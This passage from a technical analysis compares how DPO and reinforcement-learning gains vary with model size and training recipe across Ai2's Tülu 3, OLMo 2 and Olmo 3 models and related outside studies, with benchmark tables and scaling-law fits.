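| Setting | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Passes | Mixed prompts, then mathematics | Mixed prompts | Mixed prompts, then GSM8K, then MATH | Mixed prompts |
| Learning rate | Not listed | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Not listed | 0.05 or 0.07 | 0.1, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.1 |
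| Most episodes | Not listed | 100,000 | 200,000 | Not listed |

Walsh and colleagues added the second and third passes at 13B because the first had left GSM8K and MATH scores below those of an earlier development model. The GSM8K score rose in the second pass, and both scores rose in the third. Walsh and colleagues do not describe a second pass at 1B, but an outside study does, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). To test whether one can detect which documents a model has learned from, they retrained OLMo 2 1B, following Ai2's post-training configuration, which has one RLVR pass on mathematics and instruction prompts and a second on mathematics prompts only. The released 1B model is step 2,000 of the second pass.

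The extra mathematics pass explains the pattern of gains better than model size does. In each pair of models that share an SFT dataset and an algorithm, the model with the extra pass gained more on MATH. The 13B model gained more than the 7B, and the 1B gained more than the 32B.

The same division holds across all seven Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models:

| Model | Pass on mathematics alone | MATH gain from RLVR |
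|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | Yes, its only pass | 7.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Yes, after a mixed pass | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | Yes, two after a mixed pass | 4.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | No | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | No | 2.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | No | 1.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | No | 0.7 |

The three models trained only on mathematics gained the most, and they include both the smallest and the largest model. Gains show no clear trend with size among these three models or among the others. If a mathematics-only pass made no difference, these three models would have a 1 in 35 chance of taking the top three places.

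That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the grouping was based on the results. Extra passes also add training, so the benefit could come from longer training rather than from leaving out other prompts. At 13B, Ai2 added passes until the scores improved, which makes a larger final gain almost inevitable. Still, the training data explains both the 1B and 405B results, while an effect that grows with size explains only one.

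OLMo 2's combined MATH gains from DPO and RLVR grow with model size beyond 7B. They are 7.5 points at 1B, 7.2 at 7B, 9.7 at 13B and 13.8 at 32B. DPO produced most of that growth. In Tülu 3 the combined gains fall with size, so the two model families show different trends for the combined stages as well as for RLVR alone.

RLVR produced smaller gains on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics test, adding 1.4 points at both 7B and 13B and 0.2 at 32B. The 13B model gained nearly twice as many points as the 7B model on MATH but no more on DeepMind Mathematics, so its extra training passes may have mostly improved performance on problems like those it was trained on. The 32B model's largest gain on an unseen test was in instruction following, with 6.3 points on IFEval-OOD compared with 1.8 on IFEval itself.

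Walsh and colleagues also ran up to four random seeds with the final settings at 7B and 13B. If they released the best of these runs, the gains at those sizes are probably somewhat too high.

### Olmo 3 and the extended 32B run

Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 covers a wider range of skills. The Think models train on about 105,000 prompts: 29% mathematics, 29% checkable instructions, 22% programming and 20% general chat. Ettinger and colleagues developed this mixture for the 7B model and reused it at 32B because time and compute were limited. They had removed prompts that the 7B DPO checkpoint solved in more than five of eight attempts, so the difficulty of the remaining prompts suits the 7B model better than the 32B.

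For the 32B model, Ai2 used a different safeguard. The training software drops prompts that the model always or never solves, and keeps sampling until it fills each batch with prompts on which the model's answers earn different rewards.

They also stopped dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. With that division, a correct answer gets an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only one in 16 attempts, and 1 if half the attempts are correct. Without it, and with a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. The division puts more weight on problems that are very hard or very easy for the model, and the model's size affects which problems those are.

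Ettinger and colleagues extended the 32B Think run from 750 to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1, which took another 21 days on 224 processors. There is no extended version of the 7B Think model. The table gives gains over the DPO checkpoint, with the DPO score in parentheses.

| Test | 7B | 32B, 750 steps | 32B, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.7 (92.4) | +0.2 (95.9) | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | −3.0 (74.6) | +0.8 (76.0) | +4.6 |
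| AIME 2025 | +1.9 (62.7) | +1.8 (70.7) | +7.4 |
| OMEGA | +4.5 (40.5) | +5.4 (45.2) | +8.2 |
| ZebraLogic | +5.9 (60.6) | +1.5 (74.5) | +5.6 |
| BigBenchHard | +2.9 (83.7) | +0.7 (89.1) | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.1 (75.1) | +1.6 (81.9) | +1.4 |
| IFEval | +12.3 (75.9) | +8.4 (80.6) | +13.2 |
| IFBench | +13.3 (28.3) | +13.2 (34.4) | +33.7 |
| MMLU | +3.0 (74.8) | +0.2 (85.2) | +1.2 |
| PopQA | −1.0 (24.7) | −5.1 (37.0) | −6.1 |
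| AlpacaEval 2 | +1.5 (50.6) | −4.4 (78.6) | −9.5 |
| Average of 16 tests | +2.8 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year, and OMEGA is a broader set of hard mathematics problems. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench has programming problems and IFBench has instructions with checkable constraints. The average also covers AGIEval, GPQA and two programming tests, but not safety.

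MATH is no longer a useful test of how gains vary with size, because the 32B model had only 4.1 points left to gain. The 7B model's score fell from 94.4 to 92.4 during DPO and then rose to 95.1 during reinforcement learning, so about three quarters of the reinforcement learning gain recovered what DPO had lost. Tülu 3 405B showed the same drop and rebound, which are therefore not limited to very large models.

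On the tests with the most room to improve, the two model sizes made similar gains after the shorter 32B run. Their gains were almost equal on IFBench, and the 32B model gained about one point more on OMEGA. However, these tests are close to the training data. About half of the mathematics prompts come from OMEGA's training set, and the instruction prompts include constraints from IFBench's training set.

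The 32B model's average gain is smaller than the 7B model's after 750 steps but larger after 2,300. The reversal comes from IFBench. Without it, the 32B model gains less at both stages, averaging 0.8 points after 750 steps and 1.8 after 2,300, compared with 2.1 for the 7B model. On the four mathematics tests, the 7B model gains 1.5 points on average, while the 32B model gains 2.1 after 750 steps and 5.1 after 2,300, so the extra steps matter much more than the extra parameters. Ettinger and colleagues note that performance had not fully levelled off at 2,300 steps.

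The longer run also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 69.1, its value before DPO, and PopQA ended 2.2 points below its SFT score. Extending a 7B run to the same point would show whether a smaller model makes similar late gains in mathematics and instruction following, and whether it loses as much of the chat improvement from DPO.

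## Experiments at fixed size inside the reports

In other experiments, Ai2 changed part of the recipe but kept the model's size the same, so any difference in scores must come from the recipe or from chance. Several of these changes moved scores by more than the difference in gains between sizes in the same ladder.

### Learning rate and preference data at 70B

Lambert and colleagues ran DPO on a 70B SFT checkpoint with two preference mixtures and two learning rates. The table shows the average test scores.

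| | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $2\times10^{-7}$ | Effect of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mixture | 72.74 | 71.17 | −1.57 |
| Best mixture | 71.14 | 74.35 | +3.21 |
| Effect of the best mixture | −1.60 | +3.18 | |

The lower rate hurt with one mixture and helped with the other, so the effect of the rate depends on the mixture, and vice versa. The two effects differ by 4.78 points, more than the average gain from DPO in the released 70B model (3.3 or 3.6 points, depending on which of Ai2's two sets of BigBenchHard scores one uses). With either set, the average DPO gains of the 8B and 70B models differ by at most 0.7 points.

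A developer who changed one setting at a time could easily have missed the best combination. Starting from the earlier mixture at the higher learning rate, reducing the rate lowers the score by 1.57 points and switching the mixture lowers it by 1.60, but doing both raises it by 1.61. Ai2 hardly tuned the 405B model, so its small DPO gain doesn't rule out a better pairing of data and learning rate at that size.

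One possible explanation is that the learning rate and the number of preference pairs together determine how much DPO changes the model. While developing Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic rose until the dataset reached about 75,000–100,000 pairs, and that training past the best point for a task made results worse. They therefore tuned learning rate and dataset size together. If the best 70B mixture had more pairs than the earlier one, it would have needed a lower learning rate to avoid training past that point.

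Chance is another possible explanation, because each score comes from one run. If DPO runs varied as much as the three 70B SFT seeds did, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the 4.78-point interaction would have a 95% interval of ±5.1 points. DPO runs from a shared checkpoint may well vary less.

### One data swap at two sizes

Lambert and colleagues tried few changes at two sizes. One was replacing UltraFeedback with the best mixture, which added 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. If these scores varied between seeds as much as the SFT scores did at each size, the 1.5-point difference would have an interval of about ±3.6 points.

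Their explanation, that most UltraFeedback answers came from models weaker than the 70B model, is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The new mixture also has different prompts, on-policy answers and pairs aimed at instruction following, any of which could help one size more than the other. The learning rate matters too. In the 70B experiment above, switching to the best mixture could raise or lower the score depending on the rate.

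Later work on Olmo 3 gives a further reason for doubt. Ettinger and colleagues tried to modernise Ai2's older method by using stronger models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them. The new preference pairs gave no improvement over the OLMo 2 data, and some versions did worse. They suspect the answers were so uniformly good that there was little contrast within each pair. Results improved once they included answers from weaker models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

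Answers from weak models are therefore not a problem in themselves. UltraFeedback may have limited the 70B model's performance because its chosen answers were too weak, because its pairs had the wrong kind of contrast, or for some unrelated reason. A cleaner test would be to keep the UltraFeedback prompts, have stronger models rewrite only the chosen answers, and run DPO at both sizes.

### Imitating answers or comparing them

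Another Olmo 3 experiment separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the answers it uses. Ettinger and colleagues started from a 7B Think checkpoint that had already been through SFT. They trained one copy with more SFT on the chosen answers from the delta-learning pairs, and another with DPO on the full pairs.

| Test | SFT checkpoint | More SFT on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
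|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| GPQA | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| BigBenchHard | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, including IFEval, which fell 4.5 points. Both versions were trained on the same chosen answers, but their average scores ended 8.4 points apart.

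Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen. Qwen3 32B, which wrote them, averages 83.2 on these tests, almost 13 points above the Olmo checkpoint, so a more capable model's answers aren't always good to imitate. The further SFT also left out the rest of the original SFT mixture, which may have contributed to the losses. The experiment does show that, at least for this 7B checkpoint, answers that are harmful to imitate can be useful training data when contrasted with rejected answers.

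It's unclear whether a 32B model would respond the same way. It might have less to learn from Qwen3 32B's answers, but imitating them might also do it less harm. Finding out would require repeating the same pair of runs at 32B.

### The starting checkpoint

While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues compared RLVR runs started from SFT and DPO checkpoints. Both reached similar training rewards, but the runs started from DPO usually had better test scores.

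The weaker checkpoint has to change more to reach the same reward. To raise its GSM8K success rate from 76.2%, the 8B SFT score, to 90%, a model needs a KL divergence of at least 0.063, calculated as for the 70B run earlier. Starting from 84.3%, the 8B DPO score, it needs at least 0.014. The minimum from the SFT score is more than four times as large, which leaves more room for changes that the reward does not measure.

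Ettinger and colleagues later ran a fuller comparison with Olmo 3 Think 7B. They trained from each starting checkpoint for 1,000 steps, after removing the prompts that were already easy for that checkpoint.

| Test | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
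| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

The average gains from DPO and RLVR are nearly additive. RLVR adds 1.8 points after SFT alone and 1.4 after DPO, while DPO adds 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it. The model trained with both scores higher than the one without DPO on eight of the ten tests and is at most half a point behind on the other two. These scores come from a single evaluation run, so the small differences mean little.

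Individual tests are less regular. On AIME 2025, RLVR adds 4.8 points after SFT but only 1.5 after DPO, because DPO has already provided much of the same improvement. On GPQA, RLVR lowers the score by 3.1 points after SFT but raises it by 1.6 after DPO. So even at one size, the gain from RLVR depends on what DPO did first. If DPO raises a test score more at 32B than at 7B, a smaller RLVR gain at 32B might only mean that DPO had already provided more of the improvement.

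The model with the best DPO score isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning either. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the chat data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model with shorter answers did better after reinforcement learning, and its scores rose more steadily. They conjecture that concise answers made better use of the 7B run's limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer.

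Ai2 also compared token limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 at two model sizes, 7B and 32B. Test scores hardly changed, but in informal use the 7B model behaved worse with the longer limit and the 32B model behaved worse with the shorter one. Ai2 released the 7B model trained with the shorter limit and the 32B model trained with the longer one. The better limit seems to depend on model size, though Ai2 doesn't describe the bad behaviour or say how often it occurred.

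The starting checkpoint also affects how much DPO appears to achieve. Across 16 tests, DPO raised the average score of Olmo 3 Think 7B by 2.2 points and that of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B by 7.8. Both models come from the same 7B base, but their SFT checkpoints and preference data differ. The 32B Instruct model gained 11.1 points, so the gains differed more between the two 7B recipes (5.7 points) than between the two Instruct sizes (3.3 points). Much of the difference at 7B probably reflects room for improvement, since the Think model already scored 94.4% on MATH before DPO and the Instruct model only 65.1%.

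### The KL penalty and over-optimization

In Lambert and colleagues' RLVR experiments, lower values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ often reduced the average test score, which they call over-optimization. The reward covers mathematics and checkable instructions, so a model can improve at those while getting worse at other skills.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty for Olmo 3, yet they report neither over-optimization nor unstable training. Their wider range of training prompts may be the reason. When they trained a 7B SFT checkpoint on instruction following alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on the full mixture reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

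The full mixture also produced lower training rewards in each domain than training on that domain alone, but its test scores were no lower. Some of the extra reward in the single-domain runs apparently didn't help outside training. Given this result and the similar rewards from SFT and DPO starting points in Tülu 3, training reward is a poor measure for comparing model sizes, because a large model could earn more reward than a small one without improving more on tests.

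The penalty's effect thus seems to depend on the training data. A value of $\beta$ that protects a model trained on three kinds of prompts may be unnecessary with a broader set. Tülu 3 405B trained on mathematics alone, and such narrow data seems to carry the greatest risk. Yet most of its other scores barely changed, perhaps because its run of about 75 steps was too short for over-optimization to appear.

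### Tülu 3.1 and the 405B gain

The most useful experiment for judging the 405B result is Tülu 3.1 8B, which came soon after it. Ai2 released the model on 12 February 2025, according to *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the guide to its training code. Ai2 trained it from the same DPO checkpoint as Tülu 3 8B, with the same RLVR prompts, but used GRPO instead of PPO. The table shows the gains over the DPO checkpoint, calculated from the scores in Ai2's model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*.

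| Test | 8B, PPO | 8B, GRPO | 405B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +1.7 | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| GSM8K | +3.3 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| IFEval | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| BigBenchHard | +0.2 | +3.1 | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Safety score | −1.7 | −6.0 | +1.2 |
| Average of ten shared tests | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.1 |

With the original recipe, the 405B model gained 5.7 points more on MATH than the 8B model. The new 8B recipe reduced that gap to 1.6 points, within the ±2.7 points the choice of questions could explain. But on the ten shared tests, the 8B model gained more than the 405B.

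The 405B model keeps a clearer lead in the share of MATH errors removed, at 18% compared with 10%. The choice of questions would explain a difference of only about five percentage points. But from SFT to the end of training, the 8B model with the new recipe gained 16.3 points on MATH, while the 405B model, whose score fell during DPO, gained 3.9.

The algorithm was only one of several changes:

| Setting | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3.1 8B |
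|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Episodes per batch | 224 | 768 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 2 |
| Episodes before the released checkpoint | At most 100,000 | 1,474,560 |

The longer training probably matters. The new 8B run used nearly fifteen times as many episodes as the upper limit for the old PPO run. It generated about 49 answers per MATH problem, compared with at most three in the old run and about 19 in the 405B run. The 405B model therefore gained more than the new 8B model from fewer attempts per problem. Larger models may learn faster per episode, but the 405B model may instead have quickly recovered what DPO had disrupted.

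The change in $\beta$ matters less than the values of 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for GRPO suggest. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, PPO's reward is 10 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, while GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Dividing $\beta$ by the gap gives the same relative penalty for both, $0.05/10 = 0.005$ for PPO and $0.01/2 = 0.005$ for GRPO. On prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, dividing by the standard deviation widens GRPO's gap, so the penalty has less weight.

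Ai2 also did more tuning for the new model, and tracked its test scores during training before choosing the checkpoint at step 1,920. That choice may have inflated the gains somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the new recipe's 4.1-point lead over the old one on MATH.

Tülu 3.1 8B's safety score fell by 6.0 points in the GRPO run, compared with 1.7 in the PPO run. OLMo 2 32B, which Ai2 also trained with GRPO, lost 6.0 points at the same stage, so its large loss may have nothing to do with its size. Because both 8B runs started from the same checkpoint, they are stronger evidence that the GRPO recipe lowers safety scores than the OLMo 2 results alone. The algorithm itself may not be the cause, since the GRPO run also used a higher learning rate and far longer training, which could reduce refusals too.

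Tülu 3.1 thus shows that the recipe can change the MATH gain at 8B by almost as much as the original gains differed between 8B and 405B. It can't show how the new recipe's advantage varies with size. Write $R_s$ for the new recipe's score minus the old recipe's score at size $s$. The experiment gives one value on MATH:

$$R_{\text{8B}} = 47.8 - 43.7 = 4.1$$

The change with size is $R_{\text{405B}} - R_{\text{8B}}$, but $R_{\text{405B}}$ is unknown and can't be determined from the 8B scores. If the new recipe also added 4.1 points at 405B, that model would gain 11.5 points from RLVR and its lead over the 8B model would still be 5.7 points. If the recipe added nothing, the lead would be 1.6 points, and if it added 8 points, the lead would grow to 9.6.

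The same limit applies to the 70B learning rates and the 7B Olmo 3 experiments, which both need matching runs at another size. Ai2's table of models lists the new RLVR recipe only at 8B. A 70B run from the public DPO checkpoint would take far less compute than one at 405B, and would also test whether the 0.7-point MATH gain at 70B was due to the original settings.

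## Outside studies that reuse the checkpoints or vary size under control

Researchers outside Ai2 have tested its checkpoints on new tasks, trained them on other preference data, and rerun one of its post-training pipelines. Others have used one fixed reinforcement learning recipe to train other model families at many sizes, which Ai2 did not do in any of its ladders.

### Pragmatic competence before and after DPO

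*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out why a speaker chose particular words. Each item is a short conversation with two possible replies, and the model explains the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Annotators kept 650 of 1,298 items, and each item appears twice, with the replies swapped. GPT-4.1 then compared explanations from two training stages of the same model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the later stage won.

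| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4 | 76.9 | 89.1 or 90.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

(The printed shares for 13B in the last column add up to 101%, so one of them is wrong.)

DPO's lead over SFT is widest in the largest model of each series. At 32B, DPO won about 12 comparisons for each one it lost, compared with 4 at 7B, and the choice of items can't explain a difference that large. But the 32B SFT checkpoint lost to its base model more often than it won, so DPO was compared with a weak model at that size. Against the base model, DPO did slightly worse at 32B than at 7B. In Tülu 3, the 70B model's lead over the 8B model shrinks from 22 points to 5 when DPO is compared with the base model instead of SFT.

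The prompt may partly explain the SFT results. Yu and colleagues used a template designed to get usable answers from base models, and they kept it for every stage. They also didn't control for response length, which matters when a language model is the judge. Their results agree with Ai2's finding that DPO helped OLMo 2 32B most, but they are weak evidence of a size effect because they depend so heavily on the SFT checkpoints.

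### Six preference datasets at two sizes

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran DPO on eight SFT models, including OLMo 2 1B and 7B, with five public preference datasets and their own mixture, UltraMix. They built UltraMix by filtering the five datasets, mostly for well-written prompts and for pairs in which a separate reward model also scored the chosen answer higher. In four of the five datasets, including Tülu 3's, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of the pairs.

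Both OLMo sizes were trained on the same preference pairs, whereas Ai2 had built new data for each size. The table shows the average gain in points across 14 tests.

| Preference data | 1B (33.3 before DPO) | 7B (45.0 before DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMix | +5.5 | +5.0 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | +4.3 | +3.2 |
| ORPO mixture | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +2.0 | +1.5 |
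| HelpSteer | +1.7 | +0.7 |

The 1B model gained more than the 7B model with each of the six datasets, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. At 7B, the gain varied by 4.2 points depending on the dataset. The datasets ranked in the same order at both sizes, which suggests that developers can use small models to choose data, but the comparison covers only two small sizes from one family.

Without AlpacaEval 2, Ai2's published averages also show a slightly larger gain at 1B than at 7B (3.3 points against 3.0). The larger gain is at 7B when that test is included. In both sets of results, IFEval improved more at 1B and MATH improved more at 7B. With the Tülu 3 mixture, Djuhera and colleagues measured IFEval gains of 12.1 points at 1B and 4.5 at 7B, and MATH gains of 1.2 and 6.7. Ai2's figures were 16.6 and 6.1 on IFEval, and 0.9 and 5.0 on MATH. These differences between the two sizes therefore hold with different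 preference data and testing software.

The experiment still doesn't isolate size. The learning rate was $2.5\times10^{-6}$ at 1B and $1\times10^{-6}$ at 7B, and the listed $\beta$ was 0.5 at 1B and 5 at 7B. The weaker KL penalty at 1B could explain the 1B model's small lead.

### Retraining OLMo 2 1B

The $\beta$ value of 0.5 may not be Ai2's. Banaei and colleagues, who retrained OLMo 2 1B to study traces of training documents, matched their DPO settings to Ai2's log and used $\beta = 5$ and a learning rate of $2.5\times10^{-6}$. This supplies the 1B learning rate that was missing from the OLMo 2 comparison. The 1B model had a higher DPO learning rate than the 32B model ($2\times10^{-6}$) but the smallest average gain of the four models, so a high rate alone doesn't produce a large gain. This weakens the learning rate as an explanation for the 32B model's gain but doesn't rule it out, because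 small models usually tolerate higher rates.

The reinforcement learning settings are more revealing. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. Ai2 released the checkpoint from step 2,000 of the pass on mathematics alone, which by these settings had generated

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 768}{7{,}499} \approx 205$$

answers per MATH problem. The earlier mixed pass added about 67 more if Ai2 ran it as long as Banaei and colleagues did. Tülu 3 405B had about 19. The smallest model in either ladder thus had over ten times as much practice on each problem as the largest, which makes it even harder to read the 1B model's large MATH gain as an effect of its size.

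Banaei and colleagues retrained a single size and published no benchmark scores, so their study says nothing directly about how gains vary with size. It does show how closely an outsider can repeat the recipe:

| Stage | How closely the settings matched Ai2's |
|---|---|
| SFT | Same data and most settings, but the loss averaged over tokens where Ai2 summed it; Ai2's run started from a checkpoint that is not public |
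| DPO | Same settings and number of updates, starting from the retrained SFT model |
| RLVR | Ai2's published commands, but its logged settings and exact code version are not public |

Even the published RLVR commands leave the learning rate ambiguous. They set it to $5\times10^{-7}$, but the names of Ai2's experiments include $7\times10^{-7}$ and $9\times10^{-7}$. In mid-training, a configuration file sets one term of the loss to $10^{-5}$, but the code uses $10^{-4}$ regardless.

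Banaei and colleagues dealt with this by post-training two models themselves, one with extra documents in its mid-training and one without. If they had compared against Ai2's finished model, any mismatch in the recipe would have looked like an effect of the documents. The same precaution applies to studies of size. Someone who retrains an 8B model with a new recipe should also rerun the old one, or start both runs from the same public checkpoint.

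### One reinforcement learning recipe from 0.5B to 72B

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a controlled test of size. They used GRPO to train seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They kept the learning rate ($10^{-6}$), batch size, KL coefficient and order of problems the same for every model. They ran each configuration three times and tested on 500 held-out problems.

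They fitted the share of wrong answers, $L$, as a power law in the amount of training, $X$, which can be either compute or the number of problems:

$$\log L(N,X) = -k(N)\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $k(N)$ measures how fast errors fall. $k(N)$ approaches $K_{\max}$ in very large models and is half that value at size $N_0$. For the Qwen2.5 base models, one fit against compute gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion. At 7B, $k$ is then $0.135/(1+13.1/7) = 0.047$, so ten times the compute removes about 10% of errors ($10^{-0.047} = 0.90$).

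| Qwen2.5 base model | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training (%) | 18.2 | 33.8 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 60.7 |
| Errors removed by ten times the compute (%) | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| Estimated largest possible gain (points) | 7.3 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 32.8 | 30.8 |

For the last row, Tan and colleagues used another statistical model of the same data to estimate, from the first 30% of training, how far reinforcement learning could reduce each model's errors. The possible gain more than quadruples from 3B to 32B and then levels off. Subtracting it from the final accuracy gives a rough starting score, which implies odds ratios of 1.8, 2.9, 3.3, 4.4 and 3.6. The gain therefore rises up to 32B whether it is measured in points or as an odds ratio.

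This is much better evidence for a size effect than any Ai2 ladder provides, but it has limits. The formula for $k(N)$ levels off with size regardless of the data, and only the 72B model tests what happens beyond 32B. All sizes used the same learning rate, which tests the effect of size under a fixed recipe. But if the best rate falls with size, as Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO, the rate may have been too high for the 72B model. Tan and colleagues also filtered and sorted the problems by difficulty, using Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for the sorting. A 0.5B model fails nearly all the harder ones, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so this could explain some of the small models' slow learning.

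Size also helps less when compute is fixed. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, so with the same compute, the 72B model can train on fewer than half as many tokens as the 32B model. At equal compute, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model early in training. When trained on the same number of problems, larger models made fewer errors throughout.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 Instruct models from 1B to 70B. Tülu 3 comes from the same family, but Ai2 started from Meta's base models instead of the Instruct versions. The same formula fits, with different constants. At 7B or 8B, $k$ is similar in both families (0.03 to 0.04 for the Instruct models), but at 70B or 72B it is about 0.10 for Qwen2.5 and 0.07 or 0.08 for Llama, so how much a model gains from being larger depends on its family.

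The Llama fits predict that ten times as many training problems would remove about 8% of errors at 8B, 16% at 70B and 18% at 405B, though 405B is far beyond the range of the data. In the Tülu 3 models of those sizes, RLVR removed 3%, 2% and 18% of errors on MATH. Only the pattern across sizes is comparable, because the amounts of training differ. The predicted gain grows mostly between 8B and 70B and hardly at all between 70B and 405B, whereas Tülu 3's gain grows only between 70B and 405B. The 70B model looks like the exception, which suggests that its cautious training settings held it back.

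The standard deviation between the three repeated runs averaged at most 1.5 points for Qwen2.5, but 2.6 for Llama 8B and 4.2 for Llama 70B. If Tülu 3's runs varied that much, the difference in gain between single runs at 8B and 70B would have a 95% interval of nearly ±10 points. The true interval for Tülu 3 is probably narrower, because some of this variation comes from sampling answers to only 500 questions.

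Training on mathematics raised scores on other mathematics tests but hardly changed programming or science scores, and it made some larger models worse at logic puzzles. Tülu 3 405B showed a similarly narrow improvement after training on MATH alone. With the total amount of training fixed, Tan and colleagues saw no clear harm from using each problem up to 25 times, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting.

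### Predicting the returns to more training

A power law in errors has no ceiling below a perfect score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve that does:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. Each fit holds for one model and one dataset.

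Suppose two models can both eventually gain 20 points, with $B = 1$, but the large one has $C_{\text{mid}} = 1$ and the small one has $C_{\text{mid}} = 4$. At $C = 1$ they have gained 10 and 4 points, so the large model leads by 6. At $C = 16$ they have gained 18.8 and 16, so it leads by only 2.8. A comparison of stage gains therefore depends on when each run stopped, and the runs in Ai2's ladders stopped at very different points.

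Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 processor-hours, mostly to train an 8B model on mathematics. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted its course up to 100,000 hours. Some choices in the training recipe, such as how to normalize advantages, mainly changed how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. Computing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a larger difference than that between any two Tülu 3 models' RLVR gains on MATH. Some recipes that led early fell behind later, so researchers who rely on a short run of a small model can choose the wrong recipe.

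They varied size only once, by training Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that Scout surpassed the 8B model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster, but Scout and the 8B model also differ in architecture and pretraining.

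It is hard to predict early in a run how large the gains will eventually be. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99 on average), because the plateau usually appears only late. Predictions for mathematics held up well to about twice the compute used for the fit, but those for programming and planning were less reliable. Ai2 extended its Olmo 3 32B run beyond that range, to about three times its original length.

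### Over-optimization in DPO

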